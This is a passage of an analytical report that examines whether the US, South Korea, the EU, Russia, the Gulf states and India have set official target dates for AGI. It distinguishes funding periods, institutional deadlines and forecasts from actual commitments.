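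The order's deadlines run from 24 November 2025:

| Within | What the Energy Secretary has to do |
|---|---|
| 60 days | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 days | Identify the computing resources available |
| 120 days | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 days | Review laboratories that could run experiments directed by AI |
| 270 days | "Seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge |
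| One year | Report to the president, and do so every year afterwards |

This goal has a responsible official, milestones and annual reports, although its funding depends on Congress. It shows that the White House can write a detailed timetable for an AI project when it wants to. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) describes the larger ambition as doubling the productivity and impact of American research. AGI would help with that, but so might better simulations and faster laboratory robots.

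A set of specialized models could do everything the order requires. The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", meaning models trained for particular sciences. AI agents that can form and test hypotheses would arguably be a long way towards AGI, whatever the government calls them, and the requirement that the platform also support large-scale model training gives that argument some support.

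### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, does mention AGI. Section 1535 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the deputy heads of the armed services sit on it. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a database entry, the act sets three dates:

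- **1 April 2026:** the Secretary has to have set up the committee.
- **31 January 2027:** the Deputy Secretary has to report its findings to Congress.
- **31 December 2027:** the section expires.

The first date could easily be misreported as an AGI deadline. Congress Docket, a website that summarizes bills, describes an earlier Senate bill with the same April deadline that called the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress dropped "general" from the final name, but DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) still links the committee to AGI in its headline. Someone who shortened that headline and added the date could end up with "Pentagon AGI by April 2026".

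The committee's job is to prepare for AGI, not to build it. It must write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also study technologies that could lead to AGI, work out how people would override such systems, and plan defences against an enemy's use of them. Lawfare describes this work as forecasting and general planning, while Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold put more emphasis on the committee's power to make Pentagon policy. Both descriptions fit the text, and neither includes a promise that the Pentagon will have AGI by any date.

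Congress also told the committee to assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by America's adversaries. The word "any" leaves open whether they are pursuing it, a question Helberg had treated as settled a year earlier.

The act defines "artificial intelligence" and even "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. This omission matters little for planning, because a committee can prepare for several levels of ability at once, but it would weaken any later order to acquire AGI.

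Section 1535 is law and requires officials to study possible routes to AGI, so the United States rates "research direction", the same as China under the stronger translation of 通用人工智能. The American text is clearer, because "artificial general intelligence" is not open to being read as a general-purpose product. But the American study is assigned to defence planners, whereas China's science foundation pays researchers to work on the problem.

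### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. It gave agencies 30 days for most of its steps to protect government computers. They had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to the strongest models.

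The order's key term is "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The threshold measures cyber capabilities rather than general intelligence, so a model could cross it by being very good at breaking into networks but poor at many other kinds of work. The test is classified, so outsiders cannot check how high the threshold is.

The order contains a second, unrelated 30-day period. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This limits how long officials have to examine a finished model and sets no deadline for building one. The order also rules out using this scheme to create a licensing requirement.

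### OpenAI's date and the bills in Congress

The best-known American target date was set by a company, OpenAI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it reported that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI can change or drop that date on its own, and no federal official is responsible for it.

The aim is also narrower than AGI. An automated AI researcher might design experiments and train models very well but be unable to teach ten-year-olds or run a hospital ward. OpenAI's March 2028 goal is therefore not a date for AGI. Some people expect such a system to improve AI so quickly that AGI would soon follow, and they may be right, but that is a forecast about what happens after OpenAI meets its goal.

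A report that "America plans AGI by 2028" would be wrong because OpenAI set that date, not the government, and it applies to an automated AI researcher, not AGI. For 2028 to be a national AGI target, Congress or the president would have to adopt it as the date for AGI. A federal contract to buy OpenAI's system once it was ready would show only that the government wanted the system.

The main proposals in Congress would restrain OpenAI and its rivals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast capabilities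 grow.

None of the three is law, and none sets a date for reaching AGI. The 18-month period in the SAFE AI Act is the delay before most of its measures would take effect. Regulation and a target can coexist, as they did when the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power. A legal limit on the growth of AI capabilities would be much harder to combine with an AGI deadline.

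### "Super intelligence" since September 2026

The official statements that most need checking are the executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the White House fact sheet about it, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the order's purpose was to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

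Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people. In American official documents after this order, the term may cover any AI at all, including a program that sorts mail. This creates a problem similar to the one in translating Chinese documents, where an official phrase sounds like a claim about ability but may only be the name of a field. To adapt the deletion test, a reader can change "super intelligence" back to "AI" and see whether officials would have to do anything different.

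A few days later, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the president had asked for a group to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", as quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Under this test, changing "superintelligence" back to "AI" gives the Action Plan's aim of staying ahead. If Clayton meant superintelligence in the researchers' sense, he was expressing an ambition to lead the effort to build it. He gave no year in either case.

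His statement comes with a deadline, since the White House task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibility for it. Counting from early October, the report is due around the end of January 2027. It could be due a little later if the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter, which *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October.

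The task force may struggle to agree on anything as definite as an AGI target. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes its job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The administration has also shown little wish to direct AI companies, which gives it less reason to set a deadline of its own. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

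The task force's report should appear at about the same time as the Pentagon's report to Congress, which is due by 31 January and must have its unclassified part made public. The Pentagon's committee must develop "measurable goals" for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, so numbers and years are quite likely. A search of the two reports should cover "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence", because the drafters could use any of them. A task force proposal to achieve AGI by a particular year would be a recommendation until the president or Congress adopted it.

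## South Korea, Russia and the European Union

South Korea, Russia and the European Union have all referred to human-level AI in official texts. South Korea has gone furthest. Its government plans a national institute for superintelligence, and its ministries have requested nearly a trillion won for AGI research. The documents setting out these plans contain many target years.

### South Korea's AI Action Plan

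On 25 February 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, which South Korea's president chairs, approved an AI Action Plan with 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026). The plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), is also the country's official basic plan for AI for 2026 to 2028, so it can almost certainly commit the government. The committee describes the recommendations as measures that ministries have to carry out, and more than 80% of them fall due by the end of 2026.

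The committee set its many deadlines deliberately. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day* reports that when the committee presented a draft in December 2025, its vice chair, Lim Moonyoung, said each task had a deadline because speed was crucial. A committee that works this way would probably have set a year for AGI if it had wanted one. The lack of an AGI date is therefore stronger evidence that no such target exists than the same omission in China's five-year plan, whose chapters on AI and data set no dated targets.

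AGI comes up mainly in Task 13, which calls for the science ministry to set up an institute provisionally named the "National Superintelligence Research Institute". The drafters describe AGI as AI that learns and reasons by itself and comes close to human-level general intelligence, and contrast it with improved versions of today's very large models. A system slightly below human level could therefore count as AGI.

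The drafters justify the institute by pointing to the United States. They write that Washington is pursuing core AGI technologies through the research agency DARPA and through NAIRR, a scheme that gives researchers access to computing power. They describe this as part of what people call an "AGI Manhattan Project", and treat the phrase as evidence that America already has a national AGI effort. Congress's advisory commission recommended such a programme in 2024, but Congress never funded it. The drafters add that South Korea's own research consists of small, separate projects at public institutes, companies and universities.

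The instruction gives the science ministry two deadlines. By the middle of 2026 it was to agree a plan with the budget ministry, covering top researchers, funding, the institute's independence and any new laws. By the end of the year it is to open the institute, which will work on technologies that could change who leads the world in AI, with AGI as the named example. The same sentence also sets 2030 as the date by which South Korea should be among the top three countries in AI technology, which it could achieve without anyone having built AGI.

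The background to Task 13 goes further than the instruction, calling for an institute through which the state takes direct responsibility for securing superintelligence and other advanced AI technologies over the long term. Securing superintelligence is a result, so someone could reasonably rate this an undated goal. But the ministry can carry out the instruction by opening an institute, and Task 13 specifies neither a budget nor a way to tell whether the institute has succeeded.

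"Research direction" is the better finding. The evidence for it is stronger than for the same finding on China, because the term is clearer and a named ministry has to create an institute for the purpose by a stated quarter. The finding could change if the founding law or charter required the institute to build AGI.

### Korean dates that could pass for AGI deadlines

| Date | What South Korean officials have attached to it | What kind of date it is |
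|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Opening the superintelligence institute | A deadline for creating an organization |
| End of 2027 | Home-grown general-purpose AI models | A capability goal, but not AGI |
| 2028 | A place in the top three for humanoid robots | Rank |
| 2030 | First place in physical AI and a top-three place in AI technology | Rank |
| 2030 | Double the research productivity of 2023 | Research output |
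| 2032 | End of the proposed AGI research programme | A funding period |
| Early to mid-2030s | Arrival of AGI, according to industry experts | A forecast |
| 2035 | AI-assisted solutions to 12 national science problems | Research results |

The end-of-2026 date is for an institute, but a shortened headline could easily read "South Korea plans superintelligence this year". A reader who sees that headline can check whether the word "institute" was left out.

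A misreading of the 2027 date is harder to spot because it involves the same kind of translation problem as the Chinese term. 범용 means "general-purpose" and is the Korean form of the word in Japan's term for AGI. Korean officials write 범용인공지능 for AGI and 범용 AI 파운데이션 모델 for a general-purpose foundation model, the kind of model behind a chatbot. Under Task 27 of the Action Plan, which concerns the second, the science ministry is to secure internationally competitive models based on Korean technology by the end of 2027, for use in public services, industry and everyday life. The main concern is dependence on foreign models. A careless translation could turn this into "general AI by 2027", but a model could meet the goal by competing with existing foreign products.

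South Korea's plan aims for first place in physical AI by 2030, which sounds like a claim about what machines will be able to do, but it gives no measure of who is first. The plan supports this goal with work on robot models, chips and simulated environments in which robots can learn. It is much easier to check South Korea's goal of raising its share of the world market for system semiconductors (chips that process data, as opposed to memory chips) from about 3% to more than 10% by 2030.

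The science ministry also has a strategy called K-Moonshot, dated the day the Action Plan was approved. 과학기술정보통신부's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026) sets goals for science done with AI, much like those of America's Genesis Mission. The ministry aims to raise South Korea's share of the most cited 1% of papers, its measure of research productivity, from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2% in 2030. Its goals for 2035 include developing ten blockbuster drugs with AI and building a demonstration fusion reactor. The ministry does not call for building AGI, though AGI would presumably help with all of these goals.

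### The AGI research programme for 2026 to 2032

South Korea's strongest candidate for a dated AGI target is a research programme that predates the Action Plan. In February 2025 the government's AI committee listed AGI research worth about 1 trillion won as a long-term measure, in *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025). Two months later several ministries gave details in a joint follow-up, *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025):

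- **Period:** 2026 to 2032.
- **Money:** 931.3 billion won, or about $650 million at the exchange rate of the time.
- **Aim:** to attempt to secure core technologies for AGI that can understand, learn or carry out every intellectual task that people can do, in real-world conditions.

The definition, "every intellectual task that people can do", is unusually clear for a government document. It specifies human-level ability across all intellectual tasks, so the answer to the question about meaning is yes. The ministries also describe the programme as going beyond large language models, which they were funding separately as a short-term measure.

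Korean officials have sometimes used the term more loosely. An earlier initiative on AI and chips, described in a document from PACST, the president's science advisory council, listed "next-generation general AI (AGI)" as one of nine technology areas. That area covered multimodal AI and AI that reasons about cause and effect, which are research topics rather than descriptions of a human-level system.

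The commitment in the research programme is much weaker than its definition of AGI. The ministries want to "attempt" (도전) to secure core technologies. They could fail without breaking a promise. They could also succeed without achieving AGI, since a new way for machines to store memories could be a core technology and still leave most of the work undone.

The year 2032 is therefore when the programme's funding ends, not a target date for AGI. A headline promising "Korean AGI by 2032" would be wrong even if the programme's last year is arguably also the deadline for its results, because the programme is an attempt to develop parts of AGI, with no commitment to achieve the whole. The ministries would surely like to have the technologies by then, but the finding remains "research direction".

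The 931.3 billion won is the amount officials requested for the programme. In January 2025 they selected it for a preliminary feasibility study, the review that large public projects in South Korea went through before they got money. Selection did not guarantee approval, so any comparison of national AGI budgets should label the figure "requested". A favourable review and a matching line in the budget for 2026 or later would be evidence that the programme went ahead.

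The AGI spending that officials had announced was much smaller. In April 2025 the government chose ten projects to study how AGI research should be done, The Korea Times reported. The first phase cost 3.75 billion won in total, according to The Asia Business Daily, or roughly $260,000 per project, enough for some planning and a few salaries.

The government's 2026 budget proposal allocated 60 billion won to advanced AI research facilities, covering company-led "AGI readiness projects" and centres for specialized AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Lee Administration's First Budget] Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI*. The requested programme would have averaged about 133 billion won a year over seven years, more than twice the 2026 amount. This does not show that the larger request failed, because the two may not be the same programme and research budgets often start small.

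The same proposal included about 2.08 trillion won for 15,000 GPUs, more than twice as much in one year as South Korea's ministries had requested for seven years of AGI research. The GPUs could contribute more to achieving AGI than the programme with AGI in its name, but buying them does not create an AGI target.

### When an official predicts AGI

On 27 August 2026 South Korea's science ministry held a strategy meeting called "The Dawn of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Era". According to Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming*, AGI has no agreed definition, but the term commonly means AI with above-human general intelligence in many fields. Industry experts expect it in the early to mid-2030s. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the AGI era "an inevitable future" and said it was time to consider how to prepare.

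This is a forecast of what will happen, rather than a goal that the government has undertaken to achieve. The easiest way to distinguish the two is to ask whether, if the year passed without AGI, someone in the government would have failed to deliver or officials would merely have been mistaken. Nobody in Seoul would have failed if AGI arrived in 2040, because the forecast came from industry experts and no ministry was responsible for making it come true.

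"South Korea will have AGI by 2035" can be a prediction or a promise. What officials say next is usually a better guide than the wording. They tend to follow a forecast with talk of preparing for AGI, for example by protecting jobs or changing the law, and a goal with talk of building it. Two of the three speakers at the August meeting concentrated on preparation. One discussed how to share the costs and benefits of AI, and the other discussed its effects on work, health care and education. The first speaker, Kim Jae-cheol of the university KAIST, talked about how South Korea could obtain top-tier models of its own, so the ministry was also interested in building. But it did not say that the models had to be AGI or set a date for them.

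Forecasts still deserve attention, because a government that expects AGI in the early 2030s has a reason to set a target later, but they are easy to confuse with plans. The ministries drew up the proposed research programme more than a year before the meeting, and chose its last year, 2032, as the end of a seven-year funding period. The experts' forecast happens to include 2032, but this overlap does not show that Seoul has scheduled AGI for that year.

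Officials may also give a year as an estimate of how long their country has to compete. Ha Jung-woo, now the vice chair of the AI strategy committee, said in September 2026 that the "golden time" would last until at least 2030, according to 안 (2026), *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*. Koreans use this phrase for the period in which action can still make a difference, as after an accident. Ha was arguing for consistent policy, and he wanted South Korea to export AI services as well as host data centres. He was not setting 2030 as a deadline for any particular technology.

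In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that they now expected it the following year, 2026. A reader could mistake this forecast for a European AGI target because it includes a year and a comparison with people.

Her remark is not a target, for three reasons. "Approaching" human reasoning is less than matching it, and reasoning is only one human ability. Most importantly, she was arguing that a long-term budget should be flexible because nobody can predict technology several years ahead, and she wasn't asking anyone to build anything.

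The forecast also had a weak basis. When a campaign group asked for the evidence, the Commission mostly cited statements by the heads of American technology companies, and a group of scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the claim. A chief executive's prediction can therefore gain authority when the head of a public institution repeats it, even without new evidence.

### The European Union's plans

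The EU is not a national government, though it can pass laws that bind 27 of them. Most of its AI strategies are Commission "communications", which set out what the Commission intends to do and propose but are not legally binding. Anything in them that requires a law or new money also needs approval from the member states and usually the European Parliament.

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 predicts that the next generation of frontier models will bring a leap towards AGI that could match human capabilities on complex and varied tasks. This is another forecast, although it appears in a plan to build computing infrastructure. The Commission wanted up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, where European developers could train very large models. It also wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

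The finding for the EU is "mention", but it is a close call. The Commission wants Europe to be able to train the models that it expects to lead towards AGI, and someone could fairly call that support for a route to AGI. But the gigafactories would succeed if companies used them to train good models for medicine or manufacturing, and no European body has to report on progress towards AGI. The timetable for data centres, like China's computing target, is for capacity rather than AGI.

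The Apply AI Strategy, from October 2025, mostly promotes the use of AI by companies and public services in fields such as health care, energy, transport and manufacturing. The Commission also announced an initiative to bring Europe's leading AI developers together to work on frontier models. The initiative could become more ambitious, but building stronger European models is a much broader aim than AGI.

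The EU's firmest dated goal for AI, set in law by the 2022 "Digital Decade" decision, is for at least 75% of EU companies to be using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A company that moved its accounts to the cloud could count towards this adoption target without using AI.

The AI Act's duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models" began to apply in August 2025. This is a deadline for companies to follow rules about products they already sell, but people who search for the word "general" could mistake it for an AGI target.

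### Russia's strategy to 2030

Russia's national AI strategy is the easiest of these documents to misreport, because its title includes 2030 and it has a passage on creating human-like AI. President Putin approved it by decree, so it commits the national government. The 2019 definition of "universal (strong)" AI compares it to a human being, so it also passes the test of meaning reasonably well.

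The strategy's most important passage directs basic research towards fundamentally new scientific results, including the creation of universal (strong) AI. This describes what the research is for, and scientists could follow the instruction for decades without succeeding. Someone might still argue that it makes strong AI an undated goal, because "creation" is more ambitious than "explore", the word used in China's five-year plan.

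The year 2030 applies to the strategy as a whole and to its indicators, not to strong AI. Putin approved a revised version in February 2024, with numerical targets that show what officials expected to measure. By 2030, for example:

- Russia's supercomputers should have a combined power of at least 1 EFLOPS, up from 0.073 in 2022.
- Universities should produce 15,500 AI graduates a year.
- At least 80% of the population should trust AI technologies.

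The 1 EFLOPS computing target also suggests that the government was not planning to build strong AI by 2030, at least by training very large models. By the usual measure for AI chips, 1 EFLOPS is about 1% of the computing power of a 100,000-chip American cluster. Russia may have used a stricter measure, since supercomputer ratings are often based on more precise arithmetic, but the target would still be below the cluster's power.

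The 2024 revision also changed the definition of strong AI, which it describes as a type of AI that can perform various tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions without human help. It dropped the comparison with human beings, which was the most demanding part of the 2019 definition. Some of the AI agents on sale in 2026 could arguably meet the newer definition, because it does not specify how many tasks an AI has to perform or how well. If Russia announced that it had achieved strong AI, readers would first need to check which definition it was using.

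Russia counts as a "research direction" case under both versions. Russian officials gave strong AI a clearer place in national research than China's State Council gave general AI in its 2017 plan, but they did not set a date for achieving it.

### The Gulf and India

The United Arab Emirates has a national AI strategy, with 2031 in its title, that aims to make it one of the world's leading countries in AI by then. Like China's goal for 2030, this is a target for the country's rank. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, also wants its government to be "AI-native" by 2027, which means using AI throughout its public services. This is a target for adopting AI, set by one emirate rather than the federal government.

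India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. The money is for shared computing power, Indian models, datasets, training and start-ups. The five years are a funding period, as in South Korea's research programme, and the government could spend all the money well without producing AGI.

These are the best-known national programmes in the Gulf and India, and none of their dates is for AGI. A ministry could still have set a year for AGI in a document that few people outside its country have read.
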